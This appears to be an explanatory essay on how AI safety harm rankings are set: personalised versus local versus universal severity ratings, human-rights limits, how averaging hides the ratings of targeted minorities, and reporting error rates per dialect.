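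Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings instead of the average ones cut its error by 5.8 points, or 23%. The remaining error is large. GPT-5's error with the same information was no lower, at 19.5 points, perhaps because people rate some requests inconsistently.

The models could have improved without learning each person's severity ranking. Suppose someone rates three requests 20, 40 and 60, while the average ratings are 40, 60 and 80. A model that predicts the average is 20 points too high each time. Subtracting 20 from every prediction removes the error without changing the order. To measure whether personalisation improves the order, researchers would need to count the pairs of requests that the model ranks in the opposite order from the person, before and after personalisation.

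Few users would rate 100 requests before using a chatbot. A developer could instead ask just for their country or age, but these reveal much less. In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis, a rater's cultural region accounted on average for only about 5% of the differences in how strictly people rated.

Models of groups may be more useful for finding harms that a majority overlooks. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted separate models to demographic groups' safety labels. Most groups had rules that flagged items the majority labeled safe, and comparing the models identified a sizable share of these disagreements.

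Personalisation also suits some harms better than others. If a user doesn't mind swearing, a chatbot can reasonably swear in its answers to that user. But a chatbot shouldn't help a user commit fraud, even if that user considers fraud harmless, because it would harm other people.

### Can local rankings encode prejudice?

The Arab publisher's policy shows how a local ranking can encode prejudice. It requires every reference to families, marriage or gender to stay within "male/female relationships". A reward model trained to follow the policy would penalise a story about a child with two mothers. The policy also bans content that promotes harassment of minorities, so a general rule against discrimination doesn't prevent the problem.

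A severity scale based on local law carries the same risk. Bangladesh and Pakistan criminalise gay sex, so a rater who applied Pluralis's scale literally could assign the highest severity score to advice for a gay couple there.

Models themselves also show signs of a conflict between cultural variety and human rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave five models questions from an international survey of values. Models whose answers were less like those of rich Western democracies were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some agreed, for instance, that "a husband should always know where his wife is". But the study compared only five models, all now old, and they differed in many other ways, so it can't show that including more cultures caused the violations.

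In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,152 invented scenarios. The models accepted limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, and prompts could easily change their answers. Some limits on rights are legitimate, so accepting one isn't always prejudice. But the results suggest that a written policy could lead a model to accept limits it would otherwise reject.

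One option is to let countries vary the ranking only within limits based on human rights. Zhou and colleagues judged the models against regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa as well as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the standard need not be purely Western. Such limits could rule out a discriminatory policy, but they wouldn't determine whether fraud is worse than drug advice, and someone would have to interpret them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety limit rules out, who set it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

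### Does a single ranking avoid the problem?

A universal ranking also reflects the views of whoever supplied the ratings. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both where raters came from and their demographics. In one of these datasets, a comment called the Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". All five raters from traditional countries that emphasise self-expression considered it offensive, and none of the eight from secular ones did. A developer who recruited only the second group would have found no objections to the comment.

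A developer that learns of an objection still has to decide what to do about it. People can be offended by fair criticism of a church, for example, and the developer may have good reasons to allow it. Defenders of a universal ranking can accept that it reflects particular values and still argue that those values are better than local ones. They may not need that argument for weapons and serious violence, because most countries already agree about them.

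### Who disappears in an average?

Whether a ranking is local or universal, averaging can hide the ratings of the people a harm affects most. Suppose a slur targets 10% of the population, and people rate the severity of the slur and of a scam as follows.

| | Slur | Scam |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the other 90% | 3 | 5 |
| Rating by the targeted 10% | 9 | 5 |
| Average over everyone | 3.6 | 5 |
| Average of the two groups, weighted equally | 6 | 5 |
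| Highest rating by either group | 9 | 5 |

The ordinary average ranks the scam as worse, while the other two rules rank the slur as worse. More accurate ratings wouldn't resolve this, because the rules weight people's views differently.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes a possible real case. Crowdworkers compared examples of possible bias to decide which most needed investigation, and the researchers pooled their choices with a Bradley–Terry model. Examples about gender identity got the lowest priority overall, even though the AI agents had repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as wanting privacy. The study doesn't establish whether the low priority reflects the majority's lack of concern.

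*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that averaging ratings presents a value judgment as a fact. Its evidence comes from a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, each rated by three people, where a lone dissenter might hold a different view or have misread the post. The researchers call the extension of their argument to reward models a hypothesis.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends asking the affected communities directly. Giving the most concerned group the final say would protect the targets of the slur, but it would give the same power to people who consider homosexuality gravely harmful. Both groups might give a severity score of 9, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to judge, from more than their scores, whether each group suffers the harm or only disapproves of the conduct.

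Developers can at least check which groups their choice fails. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recommends publishing error rates for each language and dialect, both for harmless content that a system blocks and for harmful content that it misses. Both rates matter because reducing one can raise the other. For example, a filter that stops blocking a dialect's harmless slang may start to miss threats against the people who speak it.
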